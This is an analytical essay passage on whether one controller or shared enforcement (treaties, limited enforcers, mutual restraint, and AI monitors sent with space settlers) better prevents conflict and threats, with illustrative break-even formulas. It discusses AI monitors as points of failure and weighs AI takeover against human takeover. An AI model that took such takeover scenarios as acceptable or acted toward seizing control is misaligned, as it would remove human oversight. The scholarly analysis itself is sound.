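### Treaties that rivals can check

The weakest arrangement is a treaty that its members enforce themselves. Suppose a member that secretly breaks an arms treaty gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 10 if the others catch it. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 50 per cent. In general, to deter cheating, the chance of detection has to be above *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from undetected cheating and *L* is the loss from getting caught. If cheating could give a member control of everything, *G* might be 990.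 With *L* still at 10, inspectors would have to catch more than 99 per cent of cheats, and early enough to stop them.

Thorough inspection can also be dangerous. The political scientist Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, points out that nuclear powers rely on hiding submarines in the ocean, where sensors work badly. If inspections revealed where all of a country's weapons were, an attacker could hope to destroy them all at once. Inspectors therefore need to learn whether a country is obeying the treaty without learning where its submarines are. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests using secure AI systems as trusted intermediaries. Members could show their secrets to an AI that all of them had examined, and it would report only violations.

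AIs might also negotiate and enforce the treaties. According to *Freeing Thucydides*, leaders wouldn't have to trust these AIs completely, because a deal only has to be better than a preemptive war or falling hopelessly behind within months. But *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that the ability to make binding promises strengthens threats as well as agreements. A treaty that only limited weapons would leave Alice free to make binding threats against Bob's animals.

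### An enforcer with limited powers

A stronger arrangement gives a permanent body its own weapons and the sole job of stopping attacks and threats. Members would pursue any other aims they liked inside their borders. The obvious worry is that the strength needed to stop every war would also let this body start a war and win.

Suppose there are ten equal powers, and the enforcer is four times as strong as any one of them. It can defeat an alliance of up to three, but any five can defeat it. It couldn't stop a war between two alliances of five. To be sure of stopping every war, it would have to be stronger than all ten together, and then nobody could prevent it from ruling them. The weaker enforcer is safer, but it could still conquer the powers one at a time unless the others came to the first victim's aid.

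Members could also divide control of the enforcer's weapons. Deudney proposes that a global agency hold part of the codes for launching nuclear weapons and release them only under agreed conditions. Similarly, the enforcer's weapons could be made to work only if six of the ten members release their codes. If each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of supporting an illegitimate attack, at least six will do so about once in 6,800 cases, compared with once in ten for a single controller with the same chance. If each also has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate response, the enforcer will fail to act about once in 600 cases. Requiring nine codes would make abuse almost impossible, but any two members could then block a legitimate response, which would happen 26 per cent of the time at these odds.

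These odds get much worse if members don't go wrong independently. Six of them could agree to use the enforcer to rob the other four, or all ten could take advice from copies of the same AI.

How dangerous an international force is to its members also depends on its weapons. Deudney argues that a state that controlled Earth's orbit and could strike any target on the ground from there would in effect rule the world. An international force with the same weapons would have the same power. A force that could only intercept missiles would be far less dangerous to its members.

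However, interceptors would not stop threats that Alice could carry out in her own galaxy. To stop her, an enforcer would have to know what she was doing there and be able to overcome her defences. A body that could do this to anyone would probably meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if its members kept separate aims.

### Would extortionists consent?

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented the most destructive threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. No legal system has drawn a line that rules out threats like Alice's, which suggests to them that an objective line may be very hard to draw. The law can't forbid every demand that comes with an unpleasant alternative. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her.

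One answer is to extend the kind of universal ban described earlier to a short list of acts that nobody may commit anywhere for any reason. The list would miss harms that nobody had thought of. Members would also have a reason to exaggerate how much a rival's harmless activities upset them, to get those activities onto the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could also ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

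Alice would still lose what she gains from threats, so the others might have to compensate her for agreeing to a ban. In the earlier example, where Bob gives in 80 per cent of the time, he loses 36 on average from each threat. If the resources are worth as much to her as to him, she gains 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 1 = 23.8. If he gave her 30 to accept a ban, both would gain about 6. Both can gain only because some threats fail and do damage. If Bob always gave in, each threat would move 30 from him to her, and he would lose by offering her more than that to accept a ban.

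Buying consent also rewards people for being able to make threats, so others would acquire that ability. The members might prevent this by paying only those who could make threats before the talks began.

Actors may agree more readily to ban threats before they know whether they will make or receive them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may now accept a widely endorsed procedure that they would reject later. Someone with an even chance of turning out like Alice or Bob would lose an average of (36 − 23.8)/2 = 6.1 per threat, and should support a ban. This won't persuade someone who already knows that they care about little besides their own comfort. Anyone who later turned out to be like Alice would also want to leave, so the agreement would have to bind its members before they found out. Unbreakable contracts could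 do that, but they would also make any mistakes in the ban permanent.

### A code that enforces itself

Followers of the moral code that Bostrom describes enforce it by favouring one another, so there is no central body for anyone to bribe or capture. How many must join before an outsider follows depends on what the outsider would give up. An outsider gains by joining if *bs* is greater than *c*, where *b* is what the followers' favours would be worth if everyone joined, *s* is the share who have joined, and *c* is the income from threats that the outsider would lose. If *b* is 40, someone who earns 10 from threats joins once more than a quarter of the others have, Alice, who earns 23.8, joins once about 60 per cent have, and someone who earns more than 40 never joins.

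Followers of the code can detect an open attack more easily than a private threat that the victim quietly gives in to. They also have to decide what to do about the last holdouts. Refusing to trade with a holdout leaves it no worse off than if the followers didn't exist, but attacking it until it joins is the kind of coercion their code forbids.

A code that banned only attacks and threats might not be a singleton, since Bostrom counts a code as one only if it is detailed enough to coordinate all of society towards goals. That makes the narrower code attractive to anyone who fears concentrated power. However, nobody would be in charge of correcting it if it turned out badly, and followers who punished dissent could be as oppressive as a dictator.

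### Mutual restraint

Deudney offers a more general defence of shared power. He proposes "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another, as an alternative to the usual choice between anarchy, in which rival powers have no authority above them, and hierarchy, in which one authority rules the rest. A world government of this kind would consist of increasingly binding limits that states placed on each other, rather than an enlarged nation-state. At the same time, states would cut their nuclear forces and make them slower to use.

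Deudney's main historical example is the early United States. *The Philadelphian system* (1995) argues that the American union between 1787 and 1861 was neither a real state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, nor a system of separate states, because its members had too little independence. The union was meant to protect people from both war between the states and despotism at home.

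The arrangement lasted 74 years and ended in a civil war over slavery, the moral question that most divided its members. So mutual restraint can keep the peace for a long time among actors with different values, but it may break down when some can't tolerate what others do at home. The arrangement also protected slaveholders from interference while it lasted.

Deudney is pessimistic about how the world could get there. In the past, states formed when one group conquered its neighbours or when several groups faced a common enemy. Nuclear weapons have made conquest much harder, and Earth has no outside enemy. Bostrom suggested that a war with weapons of mass destruction could make support for a global authority grow faster, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Deudney used to share this hope but now fears that one use of nuclear weapons would lead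 to more arms racing and further attacks.

In a review of Deudney's *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) objected that the book doesn't make clear how to reach world government without the violence and hierarchy that its theory is supposed to avoid. This gap is serious, but people who want a single controller also have to explain their route, and rivals will probably resist a conqueror harder than they resist a treaty.

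### Rules before settlement

If powers divided space among themselves before anyone left, an enforcer would have less to do. Where defence has a large advantage over attack, agreed borders would need little policing once settlers had settled in. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) proposes a federal government for the solar system, established before the colonies, that would guarantee settlers' rights and leave local matters to them.

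Crawford's model is the United States after 1787. Alexander Hamilton feared that the states would fight over the western territory if they had no common judge. The states formed a federation, which later admitted 37 more. Crawford counts only one war among them and argues, partly by comparing them with South America, that they would have fought more as separate countries.

The one war killed hundreds of thousands of people, though, and the western territory already had inhabitants, who had no say in the agreement. Space may be empty, but later generations of settlers and any new kinds of AI would also have to live with a division they never accepted.

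Deudney expects space settlement to make governments more authoritarian, because Earth would have to unite and arm itself against its colonies. Crawford replies that colonies that belonged to the federation from the start would not be an outside threat. But they would have to stay in it, which is easier to ensure over short distances. A message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. By this measure, Crawford is right that the solar system is small enough for a federation. But sending a question to the nearest star and getting an answer would take more than eight years, so a federation that included other stars would have to send its enforcers along with the settlers.

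### Monitors on every ship

The hardest case for shared power is a galaxy in which any settled star system could start an unstoppable disaster, such as vacuum decay. Many independent actors are then more dangerous than one ruler who commands them all, because any one of them could start the disaster. John Locke, whom Deudney quotes in *The Philadelphian system*, held the opposite view about power in general, that it is much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 than of 100,000 separate men.

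In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, JordanStone (2026) puts the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". In an earlier essay, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone lists what a government would need to prevent them, and admits that much of the list describes God. The government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know and monitor every route to disaster, have the power to stop anyone, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid.

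A reader of that essay proposed a simpler approach, sending AI monitors with the settlers to prevent forbidden acts. How much the monitors would have to watch depends on the danger. If triggering vacuum decay took the energy of a whole star, they could look only for enormous machines. JordanStone quotes a suggestion that monitors could instantly delete anything irrelevant they saw and have little power except to alert others. But JordanStone worries about ideas so contagious and harmful that they could bring down civilisations, and a monitor could catch those only by reading everyone's messages.

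JordanStone's other main proposal is to limit each civilisation to fewer resources than it would need to cause a disaster. An enforcer with far more resources could easily defeat anyone who broke the limit, but it might become corrupt or cause a disaster itself. It would also have to supervise cooperation between civilisations, since several small ones could pool their resources. Neighbours could enforce the limit together instead, but JordanStone expects that some groups among billions of civilisations with different values would ignore it.

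Even very reliable monitors would sometimes fail. If a galaxy had 100 billion settled systems, and each system's monitor had a one in a trillion chance of failing in any year, one would fail every ten years on average. If each system also had a second monitor that was just as reliable but failed independently, both monitors in some system would fail in the same year only about once in 10 trillion years. This works only if the two monitors run different programs.

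The monitors would also need new instructions as scientists discovered new dangers. Whoever could send those instructions could order every monitor in the galaxy to forbid something else, such as criticism of the sender. JordanStone calls a central source of updates "a dangerous single point of failure". The founding powers could require most of them to approve each update, and could build the monitors to reject any order unrelated to a short list of physical dangers. They would have to agree on these rules before the first fast ships left, because monitors sent later might never catch up with them.

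### What is left for a single controller

If shared enforcement is possible, justifying a single controller requires showing that it would be better than a world with an enforcer, not just one without. In the earlier example, independent powers lose 15 per cent of attainable value in conflicts, and a controller would save 11. A limited enforcer that prevented two-thirds of those losses and used up 2 per cent of attainable value would save 8. The controller's advantage would then be only 3 per cent, so it would be the better choice only if its narrower values lost less than that. People who think that a few executed threats could ruin the future would put the controller's advantage much higher, because a limited enforcer is less able to stop threats than other kinds of conflict.

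The false-choice objection is much weaker against the case for central enforcement. An enforcer can stop cruelty behind strong defences or a reckless experiment at a distant star only if nobody can resist or evade its powers. But it doesn't need to decide what everyone else does with their galaxies. A defender of single control could reply that rivals will never agree on a limited enforcer, or that any enforcer this strong will eventually become a ruler. The second reply may well be right, but even then the ruler would at least begin under terms that many powers had negotiated.

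## When avoided conflict outweighs narrower values

The fifth premise of the case for a single controller is that the future gains more from avoiding conflict than it loses from following narrower values. A short formula can compare the gain with the loss, but any numbers in it are only illustrations for now, because nobody has measured either one.

### A break-even formula

Let *m* be the share of attainable value that many independent actors would reach if none of them armed, fought or threatened another. In practice, they waste a share *c* of all resources on arms, races and wars, and use another share *t* to carry out threats. A unit of resources used to carry out threats does *k* times as much harm as the same unit would do good in its best possible use. The many actors then reach *m*(1 − *c* − *t*) − *kt*. A single controller reaches *s* on average, after subtracting losses from plots,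 outsiders and the struggle that put it in charge.

The two are equal when *t* has the value

*t*\* = [*m*(1 − *c*) − *s*]/(*m* + *k*).

If threats take a larger share of resources than this, the controller does better.

Suppose *m* is 0.3, *c* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.05. Before any threats, the many actors reach 0.27, more than five times as much as the controller. If a unit of executed threats is only as bad as the best use is good (*k* = 1), threats have to take 17 per cent of all resources before the controller does better. The break-even share falls to 2.1 per cent if *k* is 10 and to 0.22 per cent if *k* is 100. Even 0.22 per cent would be about 44 million of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

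Ordinary waste matters much less in this example. If nobody carried out a threat, the many actors would have to waste 83 per cent of their resources before the controller did better. By comparison, countries now spend 2.5 per cent of their output on their armed forces. With a gap this wide between *m* and *s*, the case for a single controller depends on threats being carried out or on wars that destroy nearly everything.

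The formula assumes that value is proportional to resources. On moral views that cap value and count bad things separately, far smaller amounts of cruelty would ruin either kind of future.

### Where the two sides start level

The example assumes that many actors at peace would reach six times as much value as a controller, and that assumption needs justification. Suppose instead that nobody trades, and that people with the correct moral view hold 10 per cent of all power. If power stays divided, they use a tenth of the resources well. By their standards everyone else's share is worth nothing, so *m* is 0.1. Now suppose one actor takes everything, and each actor's chance of winning equals its share of power. There is then a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 1 and a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 0, so *s* is also 0.1.

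On this baseline, narrower values don't make the outcome worse on average. Even a small loss from conflict therefore favours a single controller, while any gain from trade counts against one. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* similarly finds that once there are enough powerholders, adding more makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't change its average value.

The single controller is still a much bigger gamble, because nine times in ten it leaves nothing in good hands. This matters if the first resources in good hands do more good than later ones. If value grew with the square root of the share in good hands, a certain 10 per cent would be worth about 0.32, while a 10 per cent chance of everything would still be worth 0.1.

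### What trade adds

In Forethought's model, trade could open a much larger gap. The model divides most powerholders into three types. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want just as many resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers" want a pleasant life in or near the Milky Way and care little about the rest. If the powerholders auction off space, easygoers bid for the nearby galaxies, and bodhisattvas and rivals get the distant ones cheaply. The value of the future then roughly equals the bodhisattvas' share of those distant galaxies.

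The model also allows for "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they could, for instance by starting vacuum decay. The table shows the average result if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Powerholders | Value with no destroyers | Value if one person in a million is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
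| 100 million | 50% | about 0 |

A single ruler chosen at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva, and an easygoing ruler would leave the distant galaxies unused. Ten thousand powerholders will probably include a bodhisattva who can buy those galaxies. A hundred million will almost certainly include at least one destroyer, though Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do great damage unopposed. Its best guess from these models is that 10,000 to a million powerholders would be ideal, and perhaps more given other considerations. A world can therefore have far fewer powerholders than people and still get most of the benefit of variety.

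A larger group of powerholders can also jointly fund more of the goods that everyone values a little. Forethought guesses that people might value such a good anywhere from a millionth as much as a private project to just as much, with each factor of ten equally likely. On that guess, a thousand powerholders could agree to fund about half of these goods. Powerholders might also reason better when there are more of them, because a lone dictator may hear only from people and AIs that depend on the dictator's favour. Forethought expects the first ten to a hundred powerholders to provide most of this improvement in reasoning.

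These gains depend heavily on most people being easygoing. If everyone who isn't a bodhisattva is a rival, *m* and *s* are both one in 10,000 and the result is the baseline again. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that very rich people may turn to wants that have no limit, such as collecting galaxies or building ever more shrines to themselves. Similar values don't guarantee a deal. Two people who agree that worship is what matters but worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who cares mostly about nature.

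MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose wants grow in proportion to their resources as in the whole population. If that is right and a trade like the auction takes place, *m* might be about ten times *s*. With *s* = 0.01, *m* = 0.1, *c* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, the many actors do better than a single actor if threats take less than 0.8 per cent of resources.

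### Who wins a struggle for control

The baseline also assumes that people with good values are as likely to win control as anyone else with the same power. If they hold 10 per cent of power but are half as likely to win, the chance that one of them ends up in charge is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or about 5 per cent. When there is little conflict to avoid, even a small difference matters. If the many actors waste 10 per cent of their resources and never carry out threats, the advantage of having one actor in control disappears once people with good values are just 11 per cent less likely to win than others with the same power.

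There are good reasons to expect kinder actors to be at some disadvantage in gaining power. Someone who respects other people's freedom is less willing to take it away, and a ruthless rival can use methods that a kinder one won't. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who each killed millions and took a personal interest in the torture or execution of their victims. But they concede that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and they also list autocrats with better records, including Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew.

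More systematic evidence points the same way but is weak. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020) compared 14 politicians with autocratic tendencies to 143 others, all candidates in a set of 81 elections, using personality ratings from more than 1,800 scholars. The 14 scored lower on agreeableness and higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). However, only about six scholars rated each politician. The scholars leaned slightly left on average and may have inferred a nasty personality from policies they disliked. Politicians who run for election may also differ from people who seize power.

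*A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found only 40 studies of such traits in real politicians. Four-fifths relied at least partly on ratings by other people, and half concerned the United States. The traits were associated with good results in some settings and bad results in others. These findings don't show how much less likely a decent person is to win control of the world.

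The winner might also behave better once their power is secure. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) predicts that usurpers would be worse than average, but notes that people often behave badly to get ahead. A ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone. This wouldn't help with a ruler who enjoys cruelty or wants revenge.

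A secure ruler might also have more to give away. Someone whose personal wants are satisfied could spend nearly all the rest on others, even if they cared about others only slightly. This is one of the better arguments for a high *s*, but the behaviour of rich people today gives it little support. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their fortunes earn.

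The controller could also be an AI. Forethought leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would do less harm than a human one. Developers try to reward AIs for kindness, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and an AI seems less likely to be sadistic or vengeful. But a takeover would be evidence that the AI's training had failed. Training on automated tasks might also produce an AI that cares mostly about efficiency and fills the universe with things of no value to anyone else. That outcome would make *s* close to 0, but not negative.

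Those who hold power in a multipolar future will also have competed for it, so selection may lower *m* too. It probably lowers *s* more, because a single controller has to win every stage of the contest, and people with better values keep no power they could use to trade.

### A cruel controller

A controller who merely wastes the universe produces a future worth about 0, but a cruel one can produce a future worse than extinction. Althaus and Baumann warn that nobody would be left to restrain such a person once they had permanent control. Suppose the controller is cruel with probability *p*, and a cruel controller spends a share *u* of resources on cruelty that is as bad per unit as executed threats. Then *s* falls by about *kpu*, and the break-even share rises by *kpu*/(*m* + *k*).

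The table uses the first example again, with *m* at 0.3, *c* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.05 before this loss. The last column assumes a 5 per cent chance that the controller spends a fifth of all resources on cruelty.

| Harm per unit (*k*) | Break-even with no cruel controller | Break-even with a 5% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 18% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.22% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

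The cruel controller hardly changes the result when *k* is small. As *k* grows, the break-even share approaches *pu*, which is 1 per cent here, and the other numbers stop mattering. People who think terrible suffering outweighs almost everything else therefore have to ask whether *t* is larger than *pu*. They can't justify a single controller by the danger of threats alone, because that controller could cause the same suffering without making any threats.

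Cruel people would also hold some power in a multipolar future. If nobody stopped them, that future would suffer a similar loss, and a single controller would be worse only to the extent that cruel people's chance of winning control exceeded their share of power. If they held 2 per cent of power but had a 5 per cent chance of winning control, the number to compare with *t* would be 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6 per cent. Other powers in a multipolar future could reduce the loss by outlawing cruelty or paying people to give it up, which nobody could do under a cruel controller.

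People with ordinary personalities can be cruel. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of those in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan gave the same three answers. They favoured creating a hell where the wicked would suffer terribly without end, if one doesn't already exist. When asked separately how long such people should be in unbearable pain, they chose "forever", and they said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this.

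If 12 per cent of possible controllers would really punish 1 per cent of people, and doing so took 1 per cent of resources, *pu* would be 0.12 per cent. In the first example, this would raise the break-even share at *k* = 100 from 0.22 to 0.34 per cent. But answering a survey has no consequences, and someone with real power and good advice might reconsider. Punishing only people alive today would also take a negligible share of the universe's resources, though it would still be horrific.

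The same people could make a multipolar future worse. Fanatics often refuse to compromise on what they hold sacred and may welcome a fight, which raises *c*. Althaus and Baumann add that malevolent people are probably more willing to make threats, which raises *t*. Having many cruel or fanatical people is dangerous under either arrangement, so knowing how many there are isn't enough to choose between the two.

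### Risks that recur

Treating conflict losses as a fixed share can also understate the danger of a war that could end civilisation in any century. Suppose independent powers run a 0.1 per cent risk of such a war each century. Their chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. Over 10,000 centuries, which is only a million years, it falls to about 1 in 22,000.

If a civilisation faces a constant 0.1 per cent risk of destruction each century, it lasts 1,000 centuries on average. If it produces the same value in each century it survives, its expected total is the value per century divided by the risk per century. In the first example, the many actors produce 0.27 per century and the controller 0.05. Even if nobody carried out a threat, the controller would produce more in total if its risk were below 0.05/0.27 of theirs, or about 0.019 per cent a century. To keep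 its risk that low, it would have to prevent nearly every war without running much risk of destroying civilisation through a failed redesign or an accident.

These totals change greatly if the risk falls over time. If it were 1 per cent this century and halved every century after that, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 98 per cent. The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that today's danger is high but temporary. If it is true, preventing wars in the next few centuries matters enormously, but a permanent ruler would do little good after that.

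In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) use theories of international relations to defend the hypothesis. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same every century, the chance of such a disaster within 1,000 years would be 84 per cent. Jebari and Adler argue that states will probably form a world system of governance, and that this system would make wars between great powers rarer, give those powers less reason to race for dangerous weapons, and help countries cooperate against pandemics and other shared threats.

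They find predictions of such a system in three schools of thought:

- Some realists, who think states care most about survival, argue that nuclear weapons leave states no safe alternative to common control. Deudney's system of mutual restraint belongs to this school.
- The constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals. Those who are denied recognition keep struggling for it, and only a world state can guarantee it to everyone. Wendt guesses that one will form within about 200 years.
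- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to bind countries together until war becomes almost impossible, as it has within the European Union.

These theories give little support for putting one actor in control. For Jebari and Adler's purposes, a union of states would reduce the risk of extinction in much the same way as a world state. Wendt's argument even counts against rule by one actor, because subjects who lacked equal standing would keep resisting. A ruler with AI police might suppress this resistance easily, though, a possibility Wendt didn't consider in his 2003 theory.

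The prediction is uncertain. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that international institutions mostly serve powerful states, so other states won't entrust their survival to these institutions. Jebari and Adler suggest that a world system would take centuries rather than millennia to form, partly because trade grew from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. But European powers also traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914.

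Another objection is that world government might reduce the risk only slightly. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a government responsible for all of humanity would have about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as the American government, which may not be enough if the danger is very high. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit comes from removing the rivalry between states, whatever the world government's leaders care about. This is a good reply for wars and arms races, but less so for accidents that would happen under any government.

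Even if Jebari and Adler are right, they claim only that the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, would probably be survivable. They note that Deudney expects mutual restraint to stay stable at least as long as Earth is the only political power, which would no longer be true once there were independent colonies. Long-term safety might then depend on distance, the settlers' rules and how hard it is to attack. A single controller might lose its hold on distant colonies for similar reasons, so we can't assume that the risk under its control would stay low either.

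### Deciding before the numbers are known

Comparing averages can favour making a permanent decision too early. Suppose *k* is 10 and the other numbers are the same as in the first example, but nobody knows whether threats between independent powers will take 0.5 or 5 per cent of resources. If the two are equally likely, the many actors reach 0.22 in the first case and −0.245 in the second, or about −0.01 on average, so a controller worth 0.05 looks better. But if people could wait to find out and appoint a controller only in the second case, they could expect about 0.13. Waiting would be better as long as it reduced the expected value by less than 0.08.

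People who appointed a controller immediately could not reverse the decision if threats turned out to be rare. If the controller used AI to prevent all opposition, a mistake in its values might last as long as civilisation. But waiting can also remove options. Once independent powers have settled distant galaxies behind strong defences, nobody may be able to unite them, and the harm from threats already carried out can't be undone. Delay is most useful while all the powers are still close enough to reach an agreement.

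How much they could learn by waiting is unclear because the present estimates are very rough. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, and settled on 5 to 10 per cent after studying them further. Forethought's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. There is no comparable estimate of *t*, and *k* depends partly on which moral view is correct. A change in *m* alone can reverse the answer. If many actors would reach only 0.05 in peace instead of 0.3, the controller in the first example would do better even if nobody carried out a threat.
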